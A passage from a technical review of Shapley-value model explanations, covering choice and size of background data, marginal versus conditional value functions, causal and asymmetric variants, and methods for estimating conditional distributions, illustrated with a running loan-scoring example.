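Albini, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, choose a new background for every input. Their method, CF-SHAP, explains a rejection by comparing the applicant with the 100 most similar people in the training data whom the model would accept. It still mixes the applicant's values with each neighbour's, but mixtures of similar people are less likely to be absurd. CF-SHAP also reports whether the neighbours' average for each feature is higher or lower than the applicant's value, because a Shapley value doesn't show which way to change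 a feature.

To test the method, Albini and colleagues simulated applicants who changed their most important features in the indicated direction until the model accepted them. They measured how far the applicants had to move, in percentiles of each feature. On two credit datasets and one about wine, CF-SHAP led to smaller changes more often than SHAP with standard backgrounds did. However, the standard versions took their directions from overall correlations in the data, while CF-SHAP took its directions from the neighbours, so some of its advantage may come from better directions rather than from the background. The test also assumes that people act on explanations in this way, which the study did not check with real applicants.

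Geada and colleagues start from a reference output instead. For a model of Californian house prices, they chose the lowest price in the training data and generated background rows for which the model predicts about that price. Nearly all the Shapley values were then positive, and each one showed how much a feature added to a house's predicted price compared with the cheapest houses.

Whoever chooses the background data can also manipulate the explanation. Woźnica and colleagues altered a heart-disease dataset while keeping the distribution of every variable almost the same. The partial dependence plot of the same model for one variable rose steadily on the original data but showed no such trend on the altered data. An auditor who gets the background sample from the audited company would therefore not detect such a change by checking each variable separately.

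### How many rows are enough

After choosing a population, the user still has to decide how many rows to draw from it as background data. The SHAP documentation suggests 100. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, tested how this number affects explanations. They used data on 44,918 intensive-care admissions and a small neural network that predicted whether the patient would die. They drew 100 backgrounds of each size, from 100 to 1,000 rows, and explained the same patients with each background.

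The variance of the Shapley values for age, summed over all patients, fell from 153 with 100 rows to 22 with 500 and 11 with 1,000. The drop from 100 to 1,000 rows is about 14-fold, somewhat more than the tenfold drop expected from averaging over ten times as many rows.

Yuan and colleagues also ranked the variables by total importance and divided each ranking into quarters. Most variables stayed in the same quarter across different backgrounds of 100 rows, with an average overlap of 0.87 out of 1. A stricter score for the exact order was 0.43 with 100 rows and 0.64 with 1,000. The top and bottom of the ranking were more stable than the middle.

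Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers one dataset and one network. It also used a SHAP algorithm designed for neural networks instead of KernelSHAP. Later results are mixed. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a study of a binder that can replace cement, ran KernelSHAP with 50, 100, 150 and 200 rows and found very similar overall importances each time. However, it compared averages over a whole test set, which can be steady even if the explanations of individual cases are not. Geada and colleagues also found that random rows, 100 cluster centres and the full training set of 16,512 rows gave similar explanations of the house-price model.

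*Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) chose background rows similar to the case being explained instead of adding more rows. KernelSHAP values for a medical clinic varied about 36 per cent less than with random rows. For a shop, only one of the SHAP variants showed a statistically significant reduction. The study measured variation across different anomalies, not across repeated explanations of the same one, so the reduction could also mean that different anomalies received more similar explanations.

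Some of the variation comes from KernelSHAP's random choice of coalitions rather than from the background. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that they could not control this choice with the software's random seed. They also examine separately whether a way of choosing rows gives stable explanations and whether these agree with the explanation from the full training data. A background of zeros, for example, is perfectly stable whatever the data look like.

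### When there is no suitable sample

Customers of a proprietary model can often query it but never see its training data. A hospital may be allowed to share a model but not its patients' records. Some systems have no training data at all, such as the rule-based services for credit decisions that Geada and colleagues set out to explain.

The first case is the easiest, because the background sample doesn't have to be training data. Woźnica and colleagues recommend drawing it from whatever population suits the question, so a bank that buys a scoring model can use data on its own applicants.

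The same reasoning applies when the population has changed since training. Suppose wages have risen until every loan applicant earns at least 50,000. If the background is current applicants, income gets no credit, instead of the 22.5 points it gets with the old rows. Zero is the right figure for explaining why this applicant scores higher than today's other applicants. But the training data may include few people like today's applicants, and if so, the model's outputs for them are extrapolations even before the explainer changes anything.

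Geada and colleagues developed a version of LIME for cases without any data. It draws each numerical feature from a normal distribution around its observed value, with a standard deviation of 1 per cent of that value. For the applicant with an income of 60,000, the replacement incomes would typically differ from the original by 600. Practically none would fall below the threshold of 50,000, and no replacement employment record would fall below ten years, so every sample would score 80 and all the coefficients would be zero.

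If too few samples receive one of the two decisions, the method changes more features at once and doubles the number of samples. Neither step widens the spread of a single feature, so neither would help here. A feature with a value of zero would never change. The loan example is a hard case because the model's thresholds are far from the applicant, but it shows that without the column statistics, LIME has no measure of how much applicants ordinarily differ.

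### Sites that record different features

In medical research, the data often exist but are systematically incomplete. For example, one clinic doesn't record smoking, and another has no brain scans. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for global Shapley values, which measure how much each feature reduces a model's prediction error across a population.

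The usual remedy is imputation, which fills the gaps with estimates. The simplest version gives every patient at a clinic the average value of the missing feature. The feature then can't distinguish these patients from each other, so it counts as useless for them, and its importance shrinks in the pooled data.

Li and colleagues measured the error from imputing missing values in simulations with ten features. One site had 300 complete records, and three others each had 2,000 records with two features missing. For a linear model, mean imputation gave a squared error of 0.118, of which 0.111 was bias. More records reduce random error but not this bias. A more elaborate method, which predicts each missing value from the other features, did no better. However, the simulated features were independent, so the other features could not help predict the missing ones. The simulation therefore provides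 little evidence about how well careful imputation works when features are correlated.

Their own method, FUSHAP, avoids filling the gaps. It first estimates the Shapley values $\tilde\phi$ from the complete site alone, and calculates how strongly each record there pulls the estimate up or down. It then fits a regression that predicts this pull from the outcome and the features that incomplete site $r$ does record. The final estimate is

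$$\hat\phi=\tilde\phi+\sum_r\delta_r\left(\bar\tau_r^{\text{incomplete}}-\bar\tau_r^{\text{complete}}\right),$$

where the two $\bar\tau_r$ are the average predicted pulls at the incomplete and the complete site, and $\delta_r$ is a weight chosen to minimise the variance. Suppose that the 300 complete records happen to include unusually many patients who make age look important. The average pull for age is then higher there than at the larger site, and the difference corrects the estimate downwards. If the sites' populations differ, FUSHAP also reweights their records to match the population of interest.

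In the same simulation, FUSHAP had an error of 0.052, compared with 0.175 for the complete site alone. Li and colleagues also used clinical data, with a model that predicts a cognitive test score from nine characteristics. They kept 300 complete records and deleted three features from each of three other groups of about 3,750 patients, so they could compare the results with Shapley values from complete data.

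| Model | Error with 300 complete records | Error with mean imputation | Error with FUSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 6.83 | 6.23 | 1.03 |
| Random forest | 8.54 | 16.25 | 3.25 |
| Gradient boosting | 7.35 | 10.67 | 2.79 |
| Neural network | 7.07 | 21.53 | 1.79 |

For three of the four models, adding thousands of imputed records was worse than leaving them out. Li and colleagues tested only mean imputation here, having dropped the more elaborate method after the two agreed in the simulations.

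FUSHAP has data requirements of its own. It performed poorly with 100 complete records and needed about 200 to improve on using the complete site alone. It also needs a large sample from the population of interest with every feature recorded, though without outcomes. The relationship between the features and the outcome has to be similar at all sites, and a statistical test excludes sites where it appears to differ. Without this test, one badly mismatched site made the result worse than using the complete site alone. Li and colleagues' implementation draws absent features independently of the kept ones, so it relaxes the need for complete data but not the independence assumption.

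### Attributions without calling the model

Outsiders sometimes have a model's decisions but can't query the model. A regulator, for instance, might have a table of loan applications and their scores. In *ExplainerPFN*, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) trained a neural network to estimate Shapley values from such a table alone.

ExplainerPFN's training data is synthetic. A program draws a random causal graph with up to ten variables, in which some variables influence others through functions such as a logarithm, a sine or a step. It generates a table of data from the graph, trains a small neural network to predict one of the variables, and computes that network's Shapley values. ExplainerPFN trained on hundreds of thousands of these tables and learned to predict the Shapley values from the rows and the network's predictions. Its architecture comes from TabPFN, a network that makes predictions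 for new tables after similar training on synthetic data.

The task has no unique solution, because models with the same outputs on all real data can have different marginal Shapley values, as in the earlier example with two equal features. Fonseca and Stoyanovich therefore aim to estimate the average attribution across the models that could plausibly have produced the table, given the kinds of models in the training material.

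Across 11 public datasets, the correlation between ExplainerPFN's estimates and the exact SHAP values of a random forest ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, with a median of 0.44. With a neural network in place of the forest, the median was 0.46. On American census data, where the task was to predict public health insurance from four features, the correlation was 0.32. ExplainerPFN mostly got the direction of the effects right there but greatly overstated the contribution of age.

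Even a little access to the model helps a lot. When Fonseca and Stoyanovich gave TabPFN ten genuine SHAP explanations of the forest to learn from, it beat ExplainerPFN, their own method, on seven of the 11 datasets. They recommend ExplainerPFN for a first check when nothing better is possible, and warn that it misjudges the relative size of contributions and gets worse as the number of features grows.

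ExplainerPFN also needs data, in the form of a table of inputs and predictions that represents the population of interest. It also relies on the independence assumption, because it rescales its estimates using the formula for a linear model with independent features.

### What a sampler has to learn from

Samplers that produce realistic inputs also need training data. Fitting a sampler to the available data removes the assumption that features are independent, but it takes more data than KernelSHAP does. KernelSHAP can run on four past applicants, though the result is crude. Four rows are too few to learn which incomes are usual for a 45-year-old with 20 years of employment, and each additional column adds relationships to learn. If the population changes, the sampler also needs refitting, or it will keep generating applicants from the old one.

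Pretraining on other data further reduces the need for training data. A language model can replace a missing word, and an image generator a missing patch, without any examples from the classifier's training set. The replacements then reflect the data the generator learned from, as ExplainerPFN's estimates reflect its synthetic tables. An image generator trained on everyday photographs may fill a gap in an X-ray unrealistically. The user needs real X-rays to check for this, so pretraining does not eliminate the need for data like the classifier's.

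## Should absent features be drawn independently or conditionally?

Lundberg and Lee presented KernelSHAP's marginal formula as an approximation to the conditional value function, and Aas and colleagues tried to make that approximation more accurate. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that the marginal formula is the correct quantity and the conditional definition is wrong, and that better conditional estimates therefore move SHAP away from the correct answer.

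### Observing a value and setting it

People who have worked for 20 years are older than average, so an analyst who observes 20 years of employment also learns something about the applicant's age. But typing 20 into the loan model's employment field changes nothing else on the form. In his theory of causality, Judea Pearl distinguishes observing a value from setting it, which he calls an intervention and writes as $do(X=x)$.

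Janzing and colleagues separate the features of a real person from the inputs that reach the algorithm. The two normally coincide, but an experimenter can change an input without changing the person. The inputs cause the output, and this is the only causal fact the calculation needs. How age and employment affect each other outside the computer doesn't matter. If somebody sets the inputs in $S$ and the others keep their usual distribution, the expected output $Y$ of the model is

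$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})].$$

The right-hand side is the same as line 11 of the SHAP derivation, but here it holds exactly. An intervention removes the dependence between the kept and absent features but preserves the dependence among the absent ones. KernelSHAP does the same by sampling whole background rows, while Quantitative Input Influence doesn't, because it draws each absent feature separately.

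On this reading, there is no independence assumption to remove, and drawing replacements to fit the kept values would measure something different. However, the model is still evaluated on off-manifold inputs, and accidents of training can still distort the Shapley values, as in the example with two equal features. A later method, ManifoldShap, keeps the interventions but averages only over realistic inputs.

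Janzing and colleagues also compared the two approaches on linear models, using simulated normal data and smartphone recordings of human movement. They took $\beta_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j])$ as the correct credit for feature $j$, and the marginal values came closer to it. This formula is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so the marginal method could differ from it only through sampling error. Aas and colleagues had found the conditional method more accurate on similar simulated data because they took the exact conditional values as correct. Neither experiment can settle the dispute, since each group's choice of correct answer determined which method would come closer to it.

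### Credit for features that the model ignores

In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) give an invented example in which a removals company's model recommends every man and no woman, regardless of whether they lift well. Half of the applicants are men who lift well, 40 per cent are men who don't, and the other 10 per cent are women, none of whom lift well.

A man who lifts well gets a score of 1, which is 0.1 above the average of 0.9. The marginal value function attributes all of this difference to sex. The conditional one attributes 0.05 each to sex and lifting ability, because every good lifter is a man, so knowing that somebody lifts well raises the expected score to 1. Anyone who reads the conditional explanation as a description of the model would conclude that the company cares about lifting ability as much as sex.

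Janzing and colleagues point out that giving lifting ability credit doesn't break the rule that a feature gets no credit if it never changes the value, because the rule applies to the value function $v$, not the model $f$. Lifting ability never changes the output of $f$, but it changes $v$ because it carries information about sex.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same effect in records of 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model had non-zero coefficients for only three of the ten features, but conditional Shapley values also gave credit to the other seven, which the model did not use.

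A feature's conditional credit can fall when an increase in that feature raises the model's output. Sundararajan and Najmi use the model $f=100x+y$ and a population in which the inputs (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1) are equally common. For the input (1,0), $y$ gets a credit of 16.1. Changing $y$ to 1 raises the output from 100 to 101 but lowers $y$'s credit to −7.9. In this population, $y=0$ occurs only with $x=1$, so a low $y$ is a sign of a high output even though it slightly reduces that output.

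### Explanations that change while the model stays the same

Sundararajan and Najmi estimated conditional values by averaging over the training rows that share the kept values. This fails when the input's values don't occur in any other row. If we add the loan applicant to the four background rows, the average score becomes 52, and any coalition with at least one feature matches only the applicant's own row, whose score is 80. The difference of 28 is split equally, so income, employment and age each get 9.33. The three features would also get equal credit under any other model.

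Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data made all ten credits identical. Averaging over rows with similar values avoids this, but Sundararajan and Najmi got different credits depending on whether "similar" meant within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations, and they had no clear basis for choosing. This is an objection to a particular estimator, because a tiny measurement error hardly changes the true relationship between features. But users never have the true relationship, so their choice of estimator affects the explanation.

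Marginal values depend on the data too. Merrick and Taly's second model recommends only men who lift well, so it treats sex and lifting ability symmetrically. Yet for a man who lifts well, the marginal function assigns 0.05 to sex and 0.45 to lifting, because most applicants are men and only half lift well. The marginal function does guarantee a value of zero for any feature the model ignores.

Kumar and colleagues add that conditional values depend on which columns the analyst includes. Suppose the loan data has just two yes-or-no columns, for whether income and employment reach their thresholds. In the four background rows these columns are independent, so both value functions give 22.5 to income and 12.5 to employment. If the analyst adds a copy of the employment column, which the model ignores, the marginal credits stay the same. The conditional credits become 23.33 for income and 5.83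 for each employment column, and the two employment credits add up to less than the original 12.5. If the original column were a sensitive feature and the copy a perfect proxy for it, an auditor who included both would see the sensitive feature get less than half its original credit.

Sundararajan and Najmi claim that conditional credits for the sum of two models can differ from the sum of the separate credits. The difference in their worked example comes from a related choice about which features to include. They explain each model using only the feature it uses, but explain the sum using both features. When every explanation includes both features, the credits add up.

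### Explanations based on what actually occurs

The main argument for conditional values is that they ignore the model's behaviour on impossible inputs, where nobody may ever use it. Frye and colleagues used census data to show why this matters in practice. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. Its predictions stayed the same for 98.5 per cent of the people.

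The marginal global value of sex fell to zero, but the conditional values for the two networks were similar. A model can infer a person's sex without using the sex column when other columns, such as marital status and relationship, largely determine it. Any bias in the model's decisions remains if those decisions stay the same. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this weakness. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave fairly on the inputs that KernelSHAP generates.

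Frye and colleagues also worked out what conditional values measure when the model is as good as possible. Suppose its predicted probability of outcome $y$ equals the true probability $p(y\mid x)$. Averaging over the absent features then gives

$$v(S)=\int p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)\,p(y\mid x_S,x_{\bar S})\,dx_{\bar S}=p(y\mid x_S),$$

which is the true probability of the outcome given the kept features alone. The model has disappeared from the formula. A feature gets credit for how well it predicts the outcome, whether or not the model uses it.

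They checked this using a survey of drug use. A random forest predicted whether people had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no features, most or all of them about other drugs such as ecstasy and mushrooms. With so few possible combinations of answers, they could estimate the conditional distributions by counting. They then trained a separate forest for each of the $2^{10}=1{,}024$ coalitions and used its accuracy, measured as the average probability it assigned to the correct answer, as the coalition's value. The resulting Shapley values, which measure how much accuracy a feature adds when a model can learn from it, agreed with the conditional values of the original forest and differed from its marginal values.

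The result confirms that one well-fitted model can replace 1,024 retrained ones, but it covers only one dataset, whose features are unusually easy to count. The theory doesn't guarantee agreement if the model is poor. The result also doesn't show that an explanation should measure predictive information. Janzing and colleagues could accept the experiment's results and still object that the retrained forests are different models from the one under study.

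### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) proposed that each side is right for different tasks. Marginal values are true to the model because they credit only the inputs it uses, while conditional values are true to the data because they spread credit over all the features that carry the same information. The paper supported this with one application for each.

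In the first, a logistic regression predicted whether borrowers on a lending website would default. For each applicant, Chen and colleagues ranked the features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, then used each ranking to reset up to ten features, one after another, to their averages. The predicted log odds of default, the scale on which the model is linear, fell much faster with the marginal ranking.

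The test favours marginal values by construction. In a linear model, resetting a feature to its average changes the output by exactly its marginal Shapley value, so ranking by these values puts the most effective resets first. The test therefore shows what marginal values measure, but it doesn't show that real applicants could use them, because applicants can't change features such as their age.

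The second application used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of their activity plus noise. They fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because genes the Lasso had dropped could still get credit.

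Switching to an Elastic Net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features, gave a similar improvement with marginal values. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. For linear models at least, someone who wants to be true to the data can therefore change the model and keep using marginal values, which are simpler. The drug response was simulated, so the experiment gives little evidence of how either approach would perform if the real relationship were not additive.

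The distinction between model and data is a good start, but most practical tasks involve both.

Debugging is mostly about how the model behaves, so it usually calls for marginal values, which Sarpong and Commey also recommend. If a faulty data feed records income in thousands, the loan model really does receive an applicant with an income of 60 and otherwise ordinary values, and the engineer wants to know how the model reacts to that input. But marginal values can mislead an engineer who wants to know why a detector flagged a particular case, as in the outlier experiment of Frye and colleagues. Whether the model could work without a column is a question about information, which conditional values answer if the model is well fitted.

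An audit may have to establish whether a model uses sex as an input or whether its decisions depend on sex through other features. In Merrick and Taly's example, conditional values give half the credit for open discrimination to a feature the model ignores. Marginal values fail in the opposite way in the census example, where the value for sex is zero and the decisions hardly change. An auditor needs both marginal and conditional values, but conditional credit for sex still doesn't prove unfair treatment, because sex would also get credit in a model that used only income, wherever men earn more than women.

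Chen and colleagues give a similar example from health data, in which conditional sampling gave credit to body mass index even though the mortality model did not use it. They suggest that such credit can reveal proxies for an excluded sensitive feature, but acknowledge that a simple check of correlations can too.

Recourse means telling people how to get a different decision. Marginal values suit this better than conditional values because they at least concern changes to the inputs, but Kumar and colleagues show that they can still lead to bad advice. In their one-input model, $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0 and a person with $x=1$ scores 2, so the Shapley value is 2. Since 1 is above the average $x$, this person might try to raise $x$ further, but the score would fall because it is highest at $x=1$. The conditional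 Shapley value is also 2, since there is only one feature.

In scientific discovery, the model is usually just a tool for learning about the data, so conditional values fit better. They are useful for choosing which genes to test, but they can't show which genes cause the response, because a gene with no effect gets credit if its activity rises and falls with that of a gene that does affect the response.

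### Adding a causal graph

Recourse and scientific discovery both concern changes in the world, where changing one feature often changes others. An applicant who works for another ten years will probably also earn more. Janzing and colleagues leave such effects out because their interventions change only the model's inputs. Causal Shapley values, named in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) by Heskes and colleagues, include them. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) defines the value of a coalition as $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(S=x_S)]$, where the intervention takes place in a causal graph showing which features affect which others. The literature calls both versions "interventional", although only the causal version includes the effects of one feature on another.

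New invented figures for the loan model show how independent and conditional draws differ. Half of all applicants have worked for at least ten years. Of these, 80 per cent earn at least 50,000, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The average score is 48, and the applicant with a score of 80 meets both thresholds.

Suppose that long employment raises income. Setting employment to 20 years while leaving incomes unchanged raises the average score from 48 to 55, so the direct influence of employment is 7 points. If incomes then respond, the share of applicants who earn enough rises from 50 to 80 per cent and the average score reaches 70, which adds an indirect influence of 15 points. Setting income has no indirect influence, because income doesn't affect past employment. When we average over both orders of setting the two inputs, employment gets 18.5 points, of which 11 are direct and 7.5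 indirect, and income gets 13.5.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, use the graph differently. They keep the conditional value function and change which orders of the features count:

$$\phi_i^{(w)}=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(\text{features up to and including } i)-v(\text{features before } i)\bigr].$$

Here $\pi$ is an order of the features and $w(\pi)$ is its weight. Ordinary Shapley values weight all orders equally. Asymmetric Shapley values drop the rule that equally informative features get equal credit. If causes come before their effects, a cause gets credit for everything it predicts, including what it predicts through later features. If effects come first, a cause gets credit only for what it adds to the prediction beyond them.

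| Value function and assumption | Years in employment | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 11 | 21 |
| Conditional | 14 | 18 |
| Causal, if employment raises income | 18.5 | 13.5 |
| Causal, if income prolongs employment | 6.5 | 25.5 |
| Asymmetric, employment first | 22 | 10 |
| Asymmetric, income first | 6 | 26 |

The two causal rows use the same data and model, but reversing one arrow in the graph changes which feature matters more. The frequencies don't show which direction is right. If neither feature affects the other and an unrecorded variable affects both, the causal values equal the marginal ones. The causal approach drops the independence assumption but requires the user to assume a causal graph.

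Asymmetric values require less causal knowledge, since a few known relationships are enough to restrict the orders. In their analysis of the census data, Frye and colleagues placed age, sex, race and native country before eight other features such as education and occupation. Sex had a fairly small ordinary value but the largest asymmetric value of any feature, about 3 percentage points of accuracy.

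They used the reverse order to test for discrimination in simulated university admissions. In one version of the data, more men got in only because women more often applied to the competitive department. In another, men also benefited from referrals that the data didn't record. When they placed department before gender, gender received no credit in the first version and positive credit in the second. The test requires someone to decide beforehand that choice of department is a fair reason for unequal admissions.

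For time series, the order of the features is usually known. Frye and colleagues explained a network that detected epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity with 178 time steps. Ordinary Shapley values spread the credit over the whole second. When earlier steps had to be added before later ones, the credit fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 steps, which means the remaining steps added little new information. The running total of credit closely matched the accuracy of separate networks trained on shorter recordings.

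Asymmetric values are still conditional, so they can't distinguish cause from correlation. Even if an unrecorded factor produced the whole connection between employment and income, putting employment first would give employment 22 points. Frye and colleagues warn users to have an expert verify any causal relationship they include. Kumar and colleagues consider the method's sensitivity to such prior knowledge a serious limitation.

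### Positions in 2026

Researchers don't even agree on which version is standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) calls the marginal view dominant, citing its causal interpretation and its use in the most popular software. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), from the same month, calls conditional values standard and leaves marginal ones aside. *cc-Shapley* (2026) takes a third position in its subtitle, "Measuring Multivariate Feature Importance Needs Causal Context". Sarpong and Commey match each value function to a question, a view close to that of Chen and colleagues.

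Software packages also differ on this choice. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent versions of TreeSHAP, the fast SHAP algorithm for tree-based models, use the marginal function by default and also offer an older option that follows the trees' paths. Kumar and colleagues classed that option as conditional, but in Frye and colleagues' drug-use experiment, TreeSHAP's results were closer to the marginal values. The shapr package offers several conditional estimators.

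Marginal values also have better statistical tools. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* reports that researchers have developed confidence intervals for global summaries of marginal values, while existing packages for conditional importance offer none with established guarantees. It proposes a method to provide such intervals. Without them, a user can't easily tell whether a small conditional credit reflects a real relationship in the data or estimation error.

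## Estimating conditional distributions for tabular data

A table rarely contains other rows with the same values for the kept features $S$, so anyone who accepts the conditional value function, $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$, as the right target has to estimate it. Janzing and colleagues do not accept it as the right target.

There are two ways to estimate a model's average output when some features are absent. Sampling methods generate plausible values for the absent features, run the model on each completed input and average the outputs. Regression methods predict that average directly from the kept features.

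### Weighting real rows by distance

The estimator closest to KernelSHAP still takes replacement values from real rows, but it gives more weight to rows that resemble the applicant in the kept features. Aas and colleagues measure how far row $i$ is from the input $x^*$ by

$$D_S(x^*,x^i)=\sqrt{\frac{(x_S^*-x_S^i)^{\top}\,\Sigma_S^{-1}\,(x_S^*-x_S^i)}{|S|}},$$

where $\Sigma_S$ is the covariance matrix of the kept features in the training data. The matrix puts the features on a common scale and stops two strongly correlated features from counting the same difference twice. With one kept feature, the distance is simply the difference in standard deviations. Each row gets the weight $w_i=\exp(-D_S^2/2\sigma^2)$, and the estimate is a weighted average of model outputs:

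$$\hat v(S)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,f(x_{\bar S}^{i},x_S^{*})}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

To run the model fewer times, Aas and colleagues use only the rows with the largest weights, for example enough to reach 90 per cent of the total weight.

The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, and it can change the estimate a lot. For the coalition with only employment, the nearest background row is C, who has worked for 25 years and has a low income. A small bandwidth makes the estimate depend on a few rows, and with $\sigma=0.1$ practically all the weight goes to C, giving an estimate of 30. With $\sigma=0.5$, C gets 69 per cent of the weight and D gets 24, and the estimate rises to 45. With a very large $\sigma$, all rows count equally, which brings back the independence assumption and gives the same estimate as KernelSHAP, 55.

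Aas and colleagues choose the bandwidth $\sigma$ with a statistical criterion that balances fit against flexibility. Strictly, this requires a separate search for every coalition and every input. They therefore also tested sharing one bandwidth among coalitions of the same size, and using a fixed value of 0.1.

The method works poorly when the coalition keeps many features. Many past applicants may have about 20 years of employment, but few of them will also match on age, income, debt and savings. In the experiments of Aas and colleagues, weighted rows worked very well with up to about three kept features but did worse than parametric models beyond that. The distance can also only be computed on numbers, so the user has to convert categories such as occupation first.

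### Gaussian and copula models

A parametric model replaces the search for similar rows with a formula. If all the features together follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the absent features given the kept ones are also normal. With $W=\Sigma_{\bar S S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}$, they have

$$\text{mean}=\mu_{\bar S}+W\,(x_S^*-\mu_S),\qquad
\text{covariance}=\Sigma_{\bar S\bar S}-W\,\Sigma_{S\bar S}.$$

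The subscripts pick out blocks of the matrix, so $\Sigma_{\bar S S}$ contains the covariances between absent and kept features. $W$ contains the slopes for linearly predicting the absent features from the kept ones. The mean formula starts from the absent features' ordinary averages and shifts them according to how far the kept values are from their own averages. The covariance formula subtracts the variation that the kept features account for. The user estimates $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ once from the training data, then draws replacements for any coalition and averages the model's outputs.

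In the four background rows, the average applicant is 40.5 years old and has worked for 15.75 years. For somebody with 20 years of employment, the formulas give an expected age of 45.4 with a standard deviation of 0.9, so the draws almost never include a 24-year-old with that much experience. The expected income is about 51,900 with a standard deviation of 12,400. About 56 per cent of the draws therefore reach the income threshold, and the coalition's value is 58.

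This approach is weak where the data aren't normally distributed. For a 22-year-old, the same model would make about half of the sampled employment values negative. The covariance formula doesn't contain $x_S^*$, so the model's sampled incomes are just as spread out for 22-year-olds as for 50-year-olds. If the data form two separate clusters, many draws from a single normal distribution fitted to both will fall in the gap between them.

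A Gaussian copula keeps each column's actual distribution and assumes normality only for the dependence between columns. Aas and colleagues sample from it in three steps.

1. They convert each value to its rank in its column and the rank to the corresponding value of a standard normal distribution. A median income becomes 0, and one higher than about 97.7 per cent of incomes becomes 2.
2. They draw the absent features on this scale, using the two formulas above.
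3. They convert the draws back through the ranks of the original columns.

Since the last step returns only values within each column's observed range, it cannot produce a negative length of employment. It can still combine values in impossible ways, such as giving someone more years of work than years of adulthood. A copula does not enforce known rules like this one, so they require other methods.

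*A comparative study of methods for estimating model-agnostic Shapley value explanations* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2024) added two more distributions with usable conditional formulas. The generalised hyperbolic distribution allows for skewed data with many extreme values, while the Burr distribution applies only to positive data. Both are harder to fit than the Gaussian, and neither handles categories directly.

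### Trees and autoencoders

Conditional inference trees can handle both numbers and categories without assuming a distribution. For each coalition, the method grows a tree that splits the training rows on the kept features. A statistical test selects the feature for each split, and the resulting groups, or leaves, contain rows with similar absent features. To explain the prediction for an applicant, the method finds the applicant's leaf and draws values for the absent features from the real rows in it. With employment as the only kept feature, a leaf might contain everyone who has worked for more than ten years.

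If no split passes the test, the single leaf contains the whole training set and the method reverts to independent draws, as would happen with our four background rows. A leaf can also be too broad, so that someone with 11 years of employment gets replacements from people with 40 years. The number of trees is also a problem, because $d$ features require $2^d-2$ trees, one for every coalition except the empty and the full one.

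An autoencoder avoids that growth, since one model serves all coalitions. A variational autoencoder has an encoder, a neural network that compresses a row into a distribution over a few hidden numbers $z$, and a decoder, which turns such numbers back into a row. Frye and colleagues added a masked encoder that receives only the kept features. Their estimate of the conditional distribution is

$$\hat p(x'\mid x_S)=\int p_\theta(x'\mid z)\,r_\psi(z\mid x_S)\,dz,$$

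where $r_\psi$ is the masked encoder and $p_\theta$ is the decoder. To produce one sample, the method draws $z$ from the masked encoder and then a row from the decoder. In the loan data, $z$ might represent the stage of a career, in which case 20 years of employment would lead to values of $z$ typical of people in their forties.

Training maximises

$$\mathcal L_0=\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z\mid x)}\bigl[\log p_\theta(x\mid z)\bigr]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q_\phi(z\mid x)\,\|\,r_\psi(z\mid x_S)\bigr),$$

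where $q_\phi$ is the encoder that receives the whole row. The first term is high when the decoder assigns a high probability to the real row. The second, a measure of the difference between two distributions, pushes the masked encoder to reach the same $z$ from part of the row. Frye and colleagues add another term that keeps the distribution of $z$ smooth. Olsen and colleagues used a related autoencoder called VAEAC.

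The autoencoder learns only about the data, so it can help explain several models trained on the same table. But it is the hardest sampler to set up, because the user has to choose the size of the networks, the number of hidden values and the strength of the smoothing. Repeated training runs also give somewhat different samplers.

### Regression instead of sampling

Shapley values require only the average output for each coalition, not the replacement values themselves. For any guess $c$ at that average,

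$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-c)^2\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]=\operatorname{Var}\bigl(f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr)+\bigl(v(S)-c\bigr)^2 .$$

The variance doesn't depend on $c$, so the squared error is smallest when $c=v(S)$. The conditional value is therefore the best prediction of the model's output from the kept features alone, and any regression that minimises squared error estimates it.

The procedure needs no sampler. The user runs the model once on every training row, records the outputs, deletes the columns outside $S$ and fits a regression $g_S$ that predicts the outputs from the remaining columns. The estimate for an applicant is $g_S(x_S^*)$. For the coalition with only employment, the regression uses four rows, with employment records of 2, 6, 25 and 30 years and scores of 20, 50, 30 and 80. A straight line fitted to these points gives about 50 at 20 years.

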